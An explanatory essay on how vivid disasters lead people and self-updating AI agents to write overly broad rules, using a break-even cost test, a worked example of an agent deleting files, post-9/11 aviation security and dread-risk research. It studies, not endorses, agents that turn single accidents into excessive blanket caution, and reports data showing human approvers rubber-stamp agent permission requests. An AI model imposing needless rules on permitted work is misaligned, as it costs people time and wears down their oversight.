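# How vivid worst-case stories distort the rules that people and self-updating AI learn

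## When does a rule give a bad outcome too much weight?

People often write rules after a single very bad event. A company that has lost a customer's data bans a whole class of software, or a government that has suffered a hijacking sets up a permanent security programme. Some of these rules prevent far more harm than they cause, but others cause more harm than they prevent, for years, because the people who wrote them focused on the event and thought much less about how often such events happen. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2008) described this pattern for risks that stir strong emotion. These risks tend to be unlikely, and people who face them often overestimate the benefit of precautions.

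Psychologists have studied for decades why people give bad outcomes too much weight, and they still dispute some of the findings. Some AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as editing files or writing code, now write standing instructions for themselves from experience. It is unclear whether they make the same mistake as people, because the evidence is mostly indirect and dates mostly from 2025 and 2026.

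A short calculation can partly settle whether a particular rule is a mistake, but it requires a few terms that people tend to confuse when a story is frightening.

### Probability, severity, vividness and scope

Suppose someone hears that an AI agent has wiped out a colleague's work, and immediately decides that agents must never delete anything without permission. They have made the rule without separating how likely the harm is, how bad it is, how gripping the story was and how many cases the rule will cover.

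Probability here means the share of cases in which the harm happens, so it makes sense only when the kind of case is specified, such as a deletion, a flight or a year. If two in 10,000 deletions are harmful, the chance of harm per deletion is tiny, but an office that deletes 10,000 files a year can expect about two harmful deletions a year.

Severity is how bad the outcome is if it happens, in a stated unit such as money, time or lives. It depends heavily on how much of the harm people can undo. The AI company Anthropic graded flagged sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on a scale from 0 to 10 based largely on reversibility (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

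A case from November 2026 shows how much it matters whether a loss can be reversed. An AI agent asked to renumber pages deleted a current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The files were later restored from Dropbox, an online storage service. Without that copy, Baude could have lost months of work.

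Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture an account is, regardless of how often the event happens or how bad it is. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about an alleged accident with the same coding agent, has a very vivid headline. But a reader can't tell from it how often sessions end that way or how bad the loss was, since the 48,000 files could be a life's work or temporary files that a program can regenerate in a minute.

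A rule is a standing instruction about what to do in a class of cases, and its scope is that class. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treated generality as the defining feature of a rule. A speed limit is a rule because it covers all drivers on all days, whereas "Take out this bag of trash now" is a command to one person about one act. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) called a rule overinclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not, as when a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. A rule is underinclusive when it misses cases its purpose does cover, as when a vehicle ban meant to keep the park quiet still allows loud radios. Schauer thought that some of both is unavoidable in any general rule.

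Schauer's earlier book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) points out that any rule can be written in the form "if these facts hold, then do this". "No dogs allowed" becomes "if a dog is in the restaurant, someone has to take it out". The "if" half is the rule's scope, and it rests on a rough causal belief, here that dogs tend to annoy people. The rule also excludes the many dogs that don't annoy anyone.

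A self-updating agent is an AI system that changes its own later behaviour by writing notes or rules for itself or by training further on its own experience. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the agent has to use a record in later work, not just store it.

AI systems that update themselves are already in ordinary use. Claude Code saves memory notes as it works and loads them at the start of later sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Users can also write rules for it, which apply to every file unless the user limits them to certain ones. More elaborate agents distil past episodes into general guidance, which *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) treats as central to how agents improve. That step can turn a single accident into an instruction about a whole class of cases.

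### The break-even test

Let a precaution cost C each time someone takes it. Let the harm, if it comes, have size L, and let the precaution prevent a share e of it, where e = 1 means that it always works and e = 0 that it never does. The harm would come with probability p. Whoever takes the precaution pays C every time and saves p·e·L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

p·e·L > C.

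Dividing both sides by e·L gives the break-even probability, the chance of harm at which the precaution saves exactly as much as it costs:

break-even p = C / (e·L).

Above that chance the precaution pays, and below it the precaution loses. C and L have to be in the same unit.

The test comes from weather forecasting, where *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, applied it to a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella and a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane. They left out e, in effect assuming that the precaution works completely, so their rule is to act whenever the forecast probability exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the rule is to act on any forecast above 10%. Many people would wait for a forecast that the storm was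 likely, which is far too late when the precaution costs little compared with a large loss. The loss need not be financial (Palmer and Richardson include human suffering), but someone has to be willing to put a number on it.

The formula has no term for vividness. If a more gripping account of the same event leads to a stricter rule while p, e, L and C stay the same, the rule-maker has given the harm more weight than the facts support. The one exception is when a story gives new information about probability, for instance that something everyone thought impossible has happened. In that case, p should go up.

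The formula also treats a certain loss of one minute as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand minutes. That is reasonable for small, repeated losses, but less so when a single loss would ruin someone. A person may then want to add a margin of caution, which does less harm if they state it openly instead of hiding it in an inflated estimate of p.

### A worked example: an agent that deletes files

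The numbers in this example are invented to keep the sums easy. An agent tidies a company's folders and deletes 10,000 files in a year. A harmful deletion takes 500 minutes to fix, roughly a working day. The agent could ask a person before any deletion, which takes half a minute. Suppose for now that the person always spots a harmful deletion, so e = 1.

The break-even probability is 0.5/500, or 0.1%. Asking pays if more than one deletion in a thousand is harmful.

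Over the year, two of the 10,000 deletions are harmful, or 0.02%. After the second, an upset manager orders the agent to always ask. Each question saves an average of 0.02% of 500 minutes, or 0.1 minutes, but takes 0.5 minutes, five times what it saves. Someone who insists on asking when the chance of harm is 0.02% is treating the harm as at least five times as bad as it is, so the overweighting ratio is at least 5.

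But both harmful deletions involved files with no backup, and only 200 of the 10,000 files had none. The chance of harm for a file without a backup is therefore 1%, ten times the break-even figure. Asking about one of these files takes half a minute and saves 5 minutes on average.

| Rule | Questions asked | Minutes spent asking | Minutes lost to harmful deletions | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
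| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ask when there is no backup | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A severe harm can rightly dominate a rule even when it is rare. Under the backup rule, 198 of 200 questions turn out to be unnecessary, yet the rule is still worthwhile. If each harmful deletion wasted 5,000 minutes, even "always ask" would beat never asking, although 9,998 of every 10,000 questions would be unnecessary. One has to consider L and C, as well as how rare the harm is, before rejecting a precaution.

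The manager was also right to want a rule, since 1,000 minutes a year are lost without one, but the rule's scope was too broad. The 9,800 questions about files that did have a backup took up 4,900 of the 5,000 minutes and prevented nothing. A rule made after a vivid event may cover too much in the same way. Running the test separately on each part of the scope shows whether it does, because a rule can pass on average while most of what it covers fails.

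Palmer and Richardson score a rule by how much of the possible saving it achieves. Someone who knows only how often a harm occurs can do no better than always protect or never protect, whichever loses less, and that policy scores 0. Perfect foresight scores 1. Here the best blanket policy is never to ask, which loses 1,000 minutes, while someone with perfect foresight would ask twice and spend 1 minute. The backup rule saves 900 of the possible 999 minutes, so it scores 0.90. Always asking scores about −4. Like a good weather forecast, knowing whether a file has a backup helps identify the cases where protection is worthwhile.

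Two harmful cases are not many to base a rule on. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the chance of harm between 0.002% and 0.07% for deletions in general, and between 0.12% and 3.6% for files without a backup. Both conclusions still hold, though the second only narrowly. With only one harmful deletion, the range for files without a backup would be about 0.01% to 2.8%. That range includes the break-even rate, so the count alone could not show whether the narrow rule is worthwhile, though it could still rule out "always ask". One bad event can therefore be enough to show that the widest rule is too wide but not enough to justify a narrower one, unless there is an independent reason to expect harm in the cases the narrower rule covers, as there obviously is for files without a backup.

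A serious argument for wide rules is that people also make errors when they judge case by case. *Playing by the Rules* weighs these errors against those of a blunt rule, and reducing one kind tends to increase the other. The agent, for example, might be wrong about which files have a backup. The wide rule is still worse in this example, because even an agent that missed every unprotected file would lose 1,000 minutes, while the extra questions take 4,900. With a loss of 5,000 minutes per mistake, the wide rule would be better if the agent misjudged about half of the dangerous cases.

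### When the person says yes out of habit

The assumption that e = 1 is generous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which Claude Code asked permission to run commands, and at some point replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the file example, asking about files without a backup saves time overall if the person catches more than 10% of the harmful deletions, because the question takes half a minute, which is 10% of the 5 minutes at stake. The rule still saves a little time at a catch rate of 17% or 13.6%, but it wastes time at 5%. "Always ask" would need a catch rate of 500% to break even, so it wastes time even if the person catches every harmful deletion.

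A wide rule therefore takes up time on harmless cases, and it also produces so many routine questions that people stop reading them. The true catch rates may well be higher than these, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures while promoting an automatic check to replace human approval. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, and it fits the company's usage data, in which people approve 97% of such requests.

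The automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If it did as well on deletions, checking every file would be worthwhile as long as each check took less than about five seconds, including time lost to false alarms. A wide scope is not an error in itself if the precaution takes little enough time and effort.

### The same disaster, different precautions

The attacks of September 11, 2001, led to several security measures meant to stop hijackers from crashing airliners into buildings again. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, applied the break-even test to these measures in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013). They used the version of the formula that includes the share prevented, and asked how likely an otherwise successful attack must be for each measure to pay for itself.

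The answer was 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years, for a light barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit whenever its door opens in flight. It was 2% a year for the programme that lets pilots carry guns, and more than two attacks a year for the air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers.

Both calculations use the same catastrophe for L, so the break-even figures differ only because of C and e. Barriers for the entire US fleet would cost $13.5 million a year, and the marshals cost $1.2 billion, about ninety times as much. The break-even figures differ by a factor of more than 400, so the barriers must also prevent a larger share of the harm. An official who believed that an attack like September 11 might come once in fifty years could easily justify the barriers, but would have to expect one every few months to justify the marshals on the same grounds.

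Stewart and Mueller had found a similar split in 2008, when they compared the cost per life saved in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*. Hardened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, which is below the $1 million to $10 million that US regulators typically accept, while air marshals cost $180 million.

The inputs to this calculation are partly judgement. Stewart and Mueller treated the layers of security as independent of one another, which they admit may not be true, and they acknowledge the objection that terrorists, unlike the weather, adapt to defences. But a break-even figure is useful even when nobody knows p exactly, because it is enough to know whether p is above or below it. For the marshals, the figure is so high that the measure would be hard to defend even if there were large errors in the inputs. Stewart and Mueller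 proposed instead to fit the barriers, double the budget for armed pilots and cut the marshals' funding by 75%. They expected this to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with, at most, a negligible loss of security.

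## What makes some dangers dreaded, and what does dread do to behaviour?

The attacks of September 11 killed some 3,000 people, and many Americans avoided flying for months afterwards. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) pointed out in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that preventable medical errors kill an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 patients in US hospitals every year, yet few people would stay away from a hospital because of them. Psychologists use the term dread risk for hazards, such as terrorism, that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. The number of deaths is only part of what makes a danger feel serious, and researchers began to measure the other factors in the 1970s.

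### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a study of how people saw 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The 76 raters were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013 and compared the results.

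Some raters first judged each item's risk of death, and others its benefit to society. The lowest item scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky scored 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- how voluntary the risk is
- how soon it kills
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
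- how well scientists understand it
- how far skill or care can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread in the gut
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The scales overlap a good deal. For example, if people rate a hazard as new, they also tend to think that those exposed to it don't understand it. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses such overlaps to find a few dimensions that can roughly reproduce all the ratings. Each scale has a loading on each dimension, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two go together. In 1978 two dimensions captured 80% of the variation, and in 2013 two very similar ones captured 84%.

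Psychologists now call these dimensions unknown risk and dread risk. A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. The makeup of dread risk has changed somewhat. In 1978 it mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal (a loading of 0.91), followed by gut dread (0.60) and many deaths at once (0.55). Control and consent were then part of unknown risk, but in later studies by the same researchers, lack of control and involuntariness became part of dread risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same in 2013, when gut dread (0.90) and lack of control (0.88) had the strongest loadings. The two dimensions have replicated well, but what dread means depends on who rates which hazards.

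Nuclear power was extreme on both dimensions in 1978. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth place of 30 on unknown risk but was still the most dreaded item, with commercial aviation second. Cars kill far more people than either, but people dread them much less. These are some of the average ratings from 2013:

| | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (1–7) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
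| Controllable by the person exposed (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Kills many at once (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Gut dread (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Mishap likely to be fatal (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Perceived risk of death (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 34 | 50 |

The raters knew that cars are dangerous and scored them well above aviation for the risk of death. Dread is partly separate from the belief that something often kills.

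### Do people want stricter rules for what they dread?

Slovic's 1987 review *Perception of Risk* reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk stayed close to the number of deaths expected in a year and had little to do with dread.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that a hazard's dread score still predicted how risky it seemed, but no longer reliably predicted how much risk people would accept. In 1978, raters wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they saw as riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of raters. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, which could be due to chance. Their raters gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, more or less accepted that level of risk.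 They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars five to eight times safer.

This failure is limited evidence, because some of the 2013 answers are strange. The same people apparently wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. Two-thirds of all answers were that the present risk was acceptable, so a few extreme answers probably produced such high averages. The people in the 1978 sample were socially active and environmentally minded, so they may have been unusually keen on regulation. Both studies also averaged over raters before looking for dimensions, so they show how a group sees a set of hazards and may hide large differences between individuals.

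### Driving instead of flying

Questionnaires can show what people fear but not what they will give up to avoid it. The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from the months after September 11, when Americans flew less and drove more. Air passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December.

Flying was by far the safer choice. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. At that rate, a 600-mile drive is as dangerous as fifty flights. By the break-even test, someone who made that drive purely for safety was acting as if flying were at least fifty times as dangerous as it was. It was reasonable to fear more hijackings that autumn, but it would have taken a great many to make flying as dangerous as that drive.

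Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) estimated how many people died as a result. It compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000, and found 353 more than expected, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*. That is more than died aboard the four hijacked planes.

In the 2006 article, Gigerenzer extended the count to a year. Fatal crashes had already been running nine a month above the five-year average before the attacks, so he added nine a month to the expected number. Between October 2001 and September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths.

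The excess was about 125 crashes a month on a base of roughly 3,000, about as large as the biggest swings in individual months over the previous five years. An excess that size in a single month could easily be chance, but all twelve months were above the expected number, and the excess ended when the extra driving did. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more than a year earlier. That year-over-year increase rose to about 3% for a year and then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, it jumped from 1% to 5.2% in the first three months after the attacks.

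Other ways of working out the expected number of deaths give higher totals. Projecting the January to August 2001 trend forward gives 1,018 extra deaths in October to December alone. A statistical model that allows for time trends, weather and road conditions gives almost the same result for late 2001, 327 extra deaths a month, and as many as 2,300 overall.

Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, disputed the national effect. They reanalysed the data for the first three months and found no significant nationwide rise in miles driven or in deaths. They did find more deaths in the Northeast, and more fatal accidents there in which the police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. They attributed this to people close to the attacks being under stress and driving worse.

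The national test of miles driven was weak, however, because it used only nine monthly figures and had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Data for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., show a clearer rise. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant was 27 miles higher than a year before, compared with a usual increase of 10 miles. Driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant. It also increased more in states near New York, where stress after the attacks was greatest, but this effect was weaker. If distance from New York is a fair stand-in for fear, the opportunity to drive mattered more than fear did.

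Deaths rose where driving rose, which supports Gigerenzer. But additional driving accounts for only about 185 of the 327 extra deaths a month in the statistical model. Deaths per mile also rose, by 4% nationally and 11% in the Northeast, so Su and colleagues may well be right that stress contributed to the extra deaths.

### How much of this was dread?

These figures don't show whether any particular person died because they were afraid to fly. Kuss, in a reply also called *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, warned that Gigerenzer's study risked an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Finding out whether those who died had switched from planes to cars would require investigating the individual deaths. There is some reason to doubt that they had, because most of the increase occurred on local roads, and pedestrians and cyclists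 made up a disproportionate share of the additional dead. Neither pattern fits well with frightened travellers making long interstate drives.

Some people may also have avoided airports because they had become slow. Airports introduced baggage screening at different times, which let Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) measure its effect in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*. They found that screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% on flights from the fifty busiest airports. *On the Impacts of September 11th on Intercity Passenger Travel* modelled three routes between cities and predicted that air travel's share of trips would rise from about 32% to 41% if the average inspection took one hour, and to 46% if it took half an hour.

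Gigerenzer acknowledged that 1,595 is an estimate, because a study without an experiment can't rule out every other explanation. It is fairly clear that Americans drove more than usual after the attacks and that more of them died on the roads. Fear of flying probably caused some of those deaths, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused most of them.

A later attack did not lead people to drive more. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards then avoided trains for about two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain has less of a car culture, better public transport helped people return to the trains quickly, and decades of terrorism had made an attack less of a shock.

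The Madrid case matters for anyone who writes a rule after a disaster, because people in both countries avoided what they dreaded, but the harm depended on what they did instead. So the cost C in the break-even test has to include any new danger that the precaution creates, which is easy to leave out when thinking only about the disaster.

### Is dread an error or a value?

If the new drivers only wanted to arrive alive, they made a mistake. It is harder to call a town mistaken for refusing a nearby nuclear power station, even if the station would probably kill nobody.

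In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law should follow statistical evidence instead. He argued that actual risk, not perceived risk, is what matters most of the time. According to a critical review of his later book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sunstein would test every regulation to see whether its benefits exceed its costs. The review gives the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where Sunstein thought nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone. His argument does not always favour less regulation, because people sometimes neglect serious risks too, as *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) stresses.

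Slovic argued in a 1987 review that lay people's idea of risk is richer than experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts usually omit. A death count leaves out whether the victims agreed to the risk, whether the people in danger also get the benefits, and whether an accident could kill thousands at once. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985) reports that people saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic, but had few such concerns about cars.

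The dispute later turned to culture and democracy. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued that people's fears reflect their views of how society should be organised, and that experts' cost-benefit analysis conceals the conflict between those views without resolving it. They conceded that concealing the conflict might have the advantage of keeping a divisive cultural struggle out of the law. Sunstein replied that culture affects fear largely through ordinary limits on reasoning, so a cultural explanation is not an alternative to the idea that people make mistakes. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews also influence experts, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's views as errors.

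Both sides could be right about different fears, and this can be partly tested, most simply by correcting people's facts. Gigerenzer wanted the public to know that driving a dozen miles is as risky as taking a flight. A traveller who learns this and goes back to flying had misjudged the risk. One who believes it and still drives may have another reason, such as wanting to avoid five hours of terror, which is a real harm and can be counted when comparing the two options.

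Researchers could also change one feature of a hazard at a time. If people accept less risk from a chemical plant that a company forced on a town than from an identical plant the town voted for, they are responding to consent, and most would probably defend that openly. If they accept less risk only because someone described the last accident in more detail, few would defend their reaction once they noticed the reason.

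A real value should also apply wherever the same feature occurs. Consent, for instance, can't explain why people dread flying more than driving, because the raters in 2013 considered flying slightly more voluntary. Lack of control explains some of the difference in dread, but Gigerenzer points out that the person sitting next to a driver also has little control and usually feels little fear. The largest remaining difference is that a plane crash kills many people at once. A society has some reason to care about that, and Gigerenzer mentions the theory that humans evolved to fear such losses because a small band of hunter-gatherers might not survive them. But for a traveller who only wants to survive the trip, dying in a plane crash is no worse than dying alone in a car. The potential for catastrophe is therefore a much stronger argument for a public rule about nuclear power than for a private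 decision to drive instead of fly.

It would also help if people put a number on what they value. They could say, for example, that a death from an imposed risk counts twice as much as one from a chosen risk. That weight can go into a cost-benefit calculation as part of L, the size of the harm, where others can see it and argue about it. A dread score of 5.3 out of 7 can't be used this way. If people instead express their objection by insisting that an accident is likely, they change p, the probability, and evidence can show that they are wrong about p even when their objection is a good one.

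## Do memorable events make people overestimate how common they are?

People may overestimate how likely a plane crash or a murder is because such events are easy to remember, and they take that ease as a sign that the events are common. This would raise p in the break-even test and make a rule based on it too strict. Psychologists have taught this explanation since the 1970s. Laboratory experiments support it fairly well, but the best-known evidence that it applies to real dangers, a 1978 study of how Americans judge causes of death, has not replicated well.

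### The availability heuristic

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. It is usually a good guide because people recall common things more easily than rare ones, but it misleads them when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

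In one experiment, people heard a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and twenty to less famous people of the other sex, such as William Fulbright, an American senator. Some listeners then wrote down the names they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 more famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners said whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

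The two groups of names differed in size by only one, so even a slight bias could have produced the wrong answer. Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman better shows how large the error can be. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the consonants. The median estimate was that K comes first twice as often as third. In a typical text it comes third twice as often as first, so the estimate was wrong by a factor of about four.

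### Is it how much people recall, or how easily?

The listeners found the famous names easier to recall, but they also recalled more of them. They may have compared how many men and women they could remember, rather than how easily the names came to mind. The difference matters for rules because someone who has just seen a terrible accident has only one example, but recalls it instantly. If people judge by ease, that one accident could outweigh a long uneventful record.

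Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated how easily people recall examples from how many they recall. They asked 40 German students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Most people can think of six fairly easily but struggle to reach twelve. The students then answered questions about themselves, which the researchers combined into an assertiveness score from 1 to 10. Those who had described six assertive acts scored 6.3, while those who had described twelve scored only 5.2, despite having listed twice as many examples. For unassertive acts the pattern was reversed, with scores of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The students apparently took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive (or unassertive).

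With only about ten students in each group, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A second experiment with 158 students met it, though the differences were smaller. Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether people who had to find twelve examples had ended up with weak ones. Independent judges found that the last two of the twelve were no weaker than the last two of six. In a third experiment, the effect disappeared when people could blame the difficulty on music that was playing.

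Many researchers have since used the same method. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. It estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could account for up to a third of that effect. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect. The rest may occur because people who have to list many examples also start to think of counterexamples.

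The original experiment has replicated less well. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), one project repeated twelve experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate. Much of this research is also about people's traits and attitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about how they judge the frequency of disasters.

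### Forty-one causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) provides the standard evidence about real dangers. It compared people's estimates of how common 41 causes of death were, from botulism to heart disease, with official US statistics.

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared pairs of causes of death, judging which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American and by how much. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

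In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many people die from each cause a year. Most people have little idea whether a plausible answer is in the hundreds or the hundred thousands, so the researchers gave each student one figure to start from. They told some that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

People's estimates were much too high for rare causes and much too low for common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this general tendency, then looked for a second kind of error in causes whose estimates lay well above or below the curve. The following figures come from the students who started from the number of car deaths. The typical estimate is a geometric mean, an average that a few extreme answers do not distort much. In the last column, a number above 1 means that the estimate was above the curve.

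| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate | Estimate divided by the curve's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 5 | 331 | 1.4 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.7 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate sensational causes of death, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as asthma, diabetes and heart disease. They suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. On 184 days in 1975, their local newspaper reported 278 homicides, 29 suicides and no deaths from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted how far an estimate lay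 above or below the curve relating estimates to actual death rates better than anything else they measured. When they warned people about these biases, people still could not correct for them.

This became one of the most famous findings about risk. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". Popular accounts tend to leave out that "overestimate" here can mean high relative to the students' other estimates. Their estimate for homicide was less than half the true number, and was high only compared with their even lower estimates for other common causes. Their largest overestimate in the table was for measles, which is hardly sensational, at more than sixty times too high, compared with about eight times for tornadoes.

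The break-even test needs the actual probability, and the accuracy of the students' estimates depended far more on how rare a cause was than on how dramatic it was. Their estimates also depended heavily on the figure they heard first. Those who had heard the figure for electrocution put homicide at 3,691 deaths and measles at 85. People this unsure of a number need to look it up before they base a rule on it, whether or not the danger is dramatic.

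### Did the finding replicate?

Lichtenstein and colleagues identified the causes of death furthest from the curve and described what those causes seemed to have in common. They did not test statistically whether errors differed between dramatic and quiet causes. Forty-six years later, the psychologist Thorsten Pachur ran that test and checked whether other studies had found the same thing (Pachur, 2024, *The perception of dramatic risks*).

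Pachur searched every article that had cited the 1978 study and asked researchers in the field for unpublished data. To qualify, a study had to cover at least 20 of the 41 causes and measure both people's estimates and media coverage. Only two of the 816 articles qualified. One had questioned 45 people in Germany and the other 85 in Switzerland.

Pachur then sorted the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 quiet ones, based on how the original researchers had described them, and left out two that they had not described either way. Some choices look odd, since lung cancer counts as dramatic and stomach cancer as quiet. But he also had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings agreed fairly well with his categories and led to the same overall conclusion.

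To compare estimates, news coverage and real deaths on one scale, Pachur converted each of them into a relative rank. If a cause has rank r among N causes, counting up from the rarest, its relative rank is

(r − 1) / (N − 1),

which is the share of the other causes that rank below it. The error is the relative rank of people's estimate minus the relative rank of the true number. Homicide, for instance, was really 29th of the 41 causes, which gives 28/40 or 0.70. The students in the table above placed it 34th, or 0.825, so they ranked it too high by 0.125. They ranked diabetes too low by 0.175.

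Pachur measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as probable if dramatic and quiet causes differ as they are if there is no difference. A factor of 1/8 means the opposite, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. These are the results when he compared the two categories:

| Data | Does the news overrepresent dramatic causes? | Do people overestimate dramatic causes? |
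|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The news clearly favours dramatic deaths, although the German result is weak in this comparison. Its Bayes factor rises to 62 with the drama ratings. People's estimates show the same bias only in the original American data. The German and Swiss data provide moderate evidence against it, and for the three datasets together the odds are about seven to one against it.

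Dramatic causes ranked about ten places higher in the news than equally common quiet causes, but only about one place higher in people's estimates.

### How far does this overturn the textbook account?

The new result is less decisive than the paper's title, which ends with "unbiased minds". In an appendix, Pachur added eight datasets that had estimates but no measure of news coverage, and none gives good evidence that people overestimate dramatic deaths. Across all eleven datasets, however, the Bayes factors are inconclusive, at 0.40 for the two categories and 0.67 for the drama ratings. The best estimate is that people rank dramatic causes about two places too high, with a plausible range from zero to four. With the drama ratings, the effect is also small but statistically distinguishable from zero. A slight bias is therefore possible, but a large one across these causes of death is unlikely.

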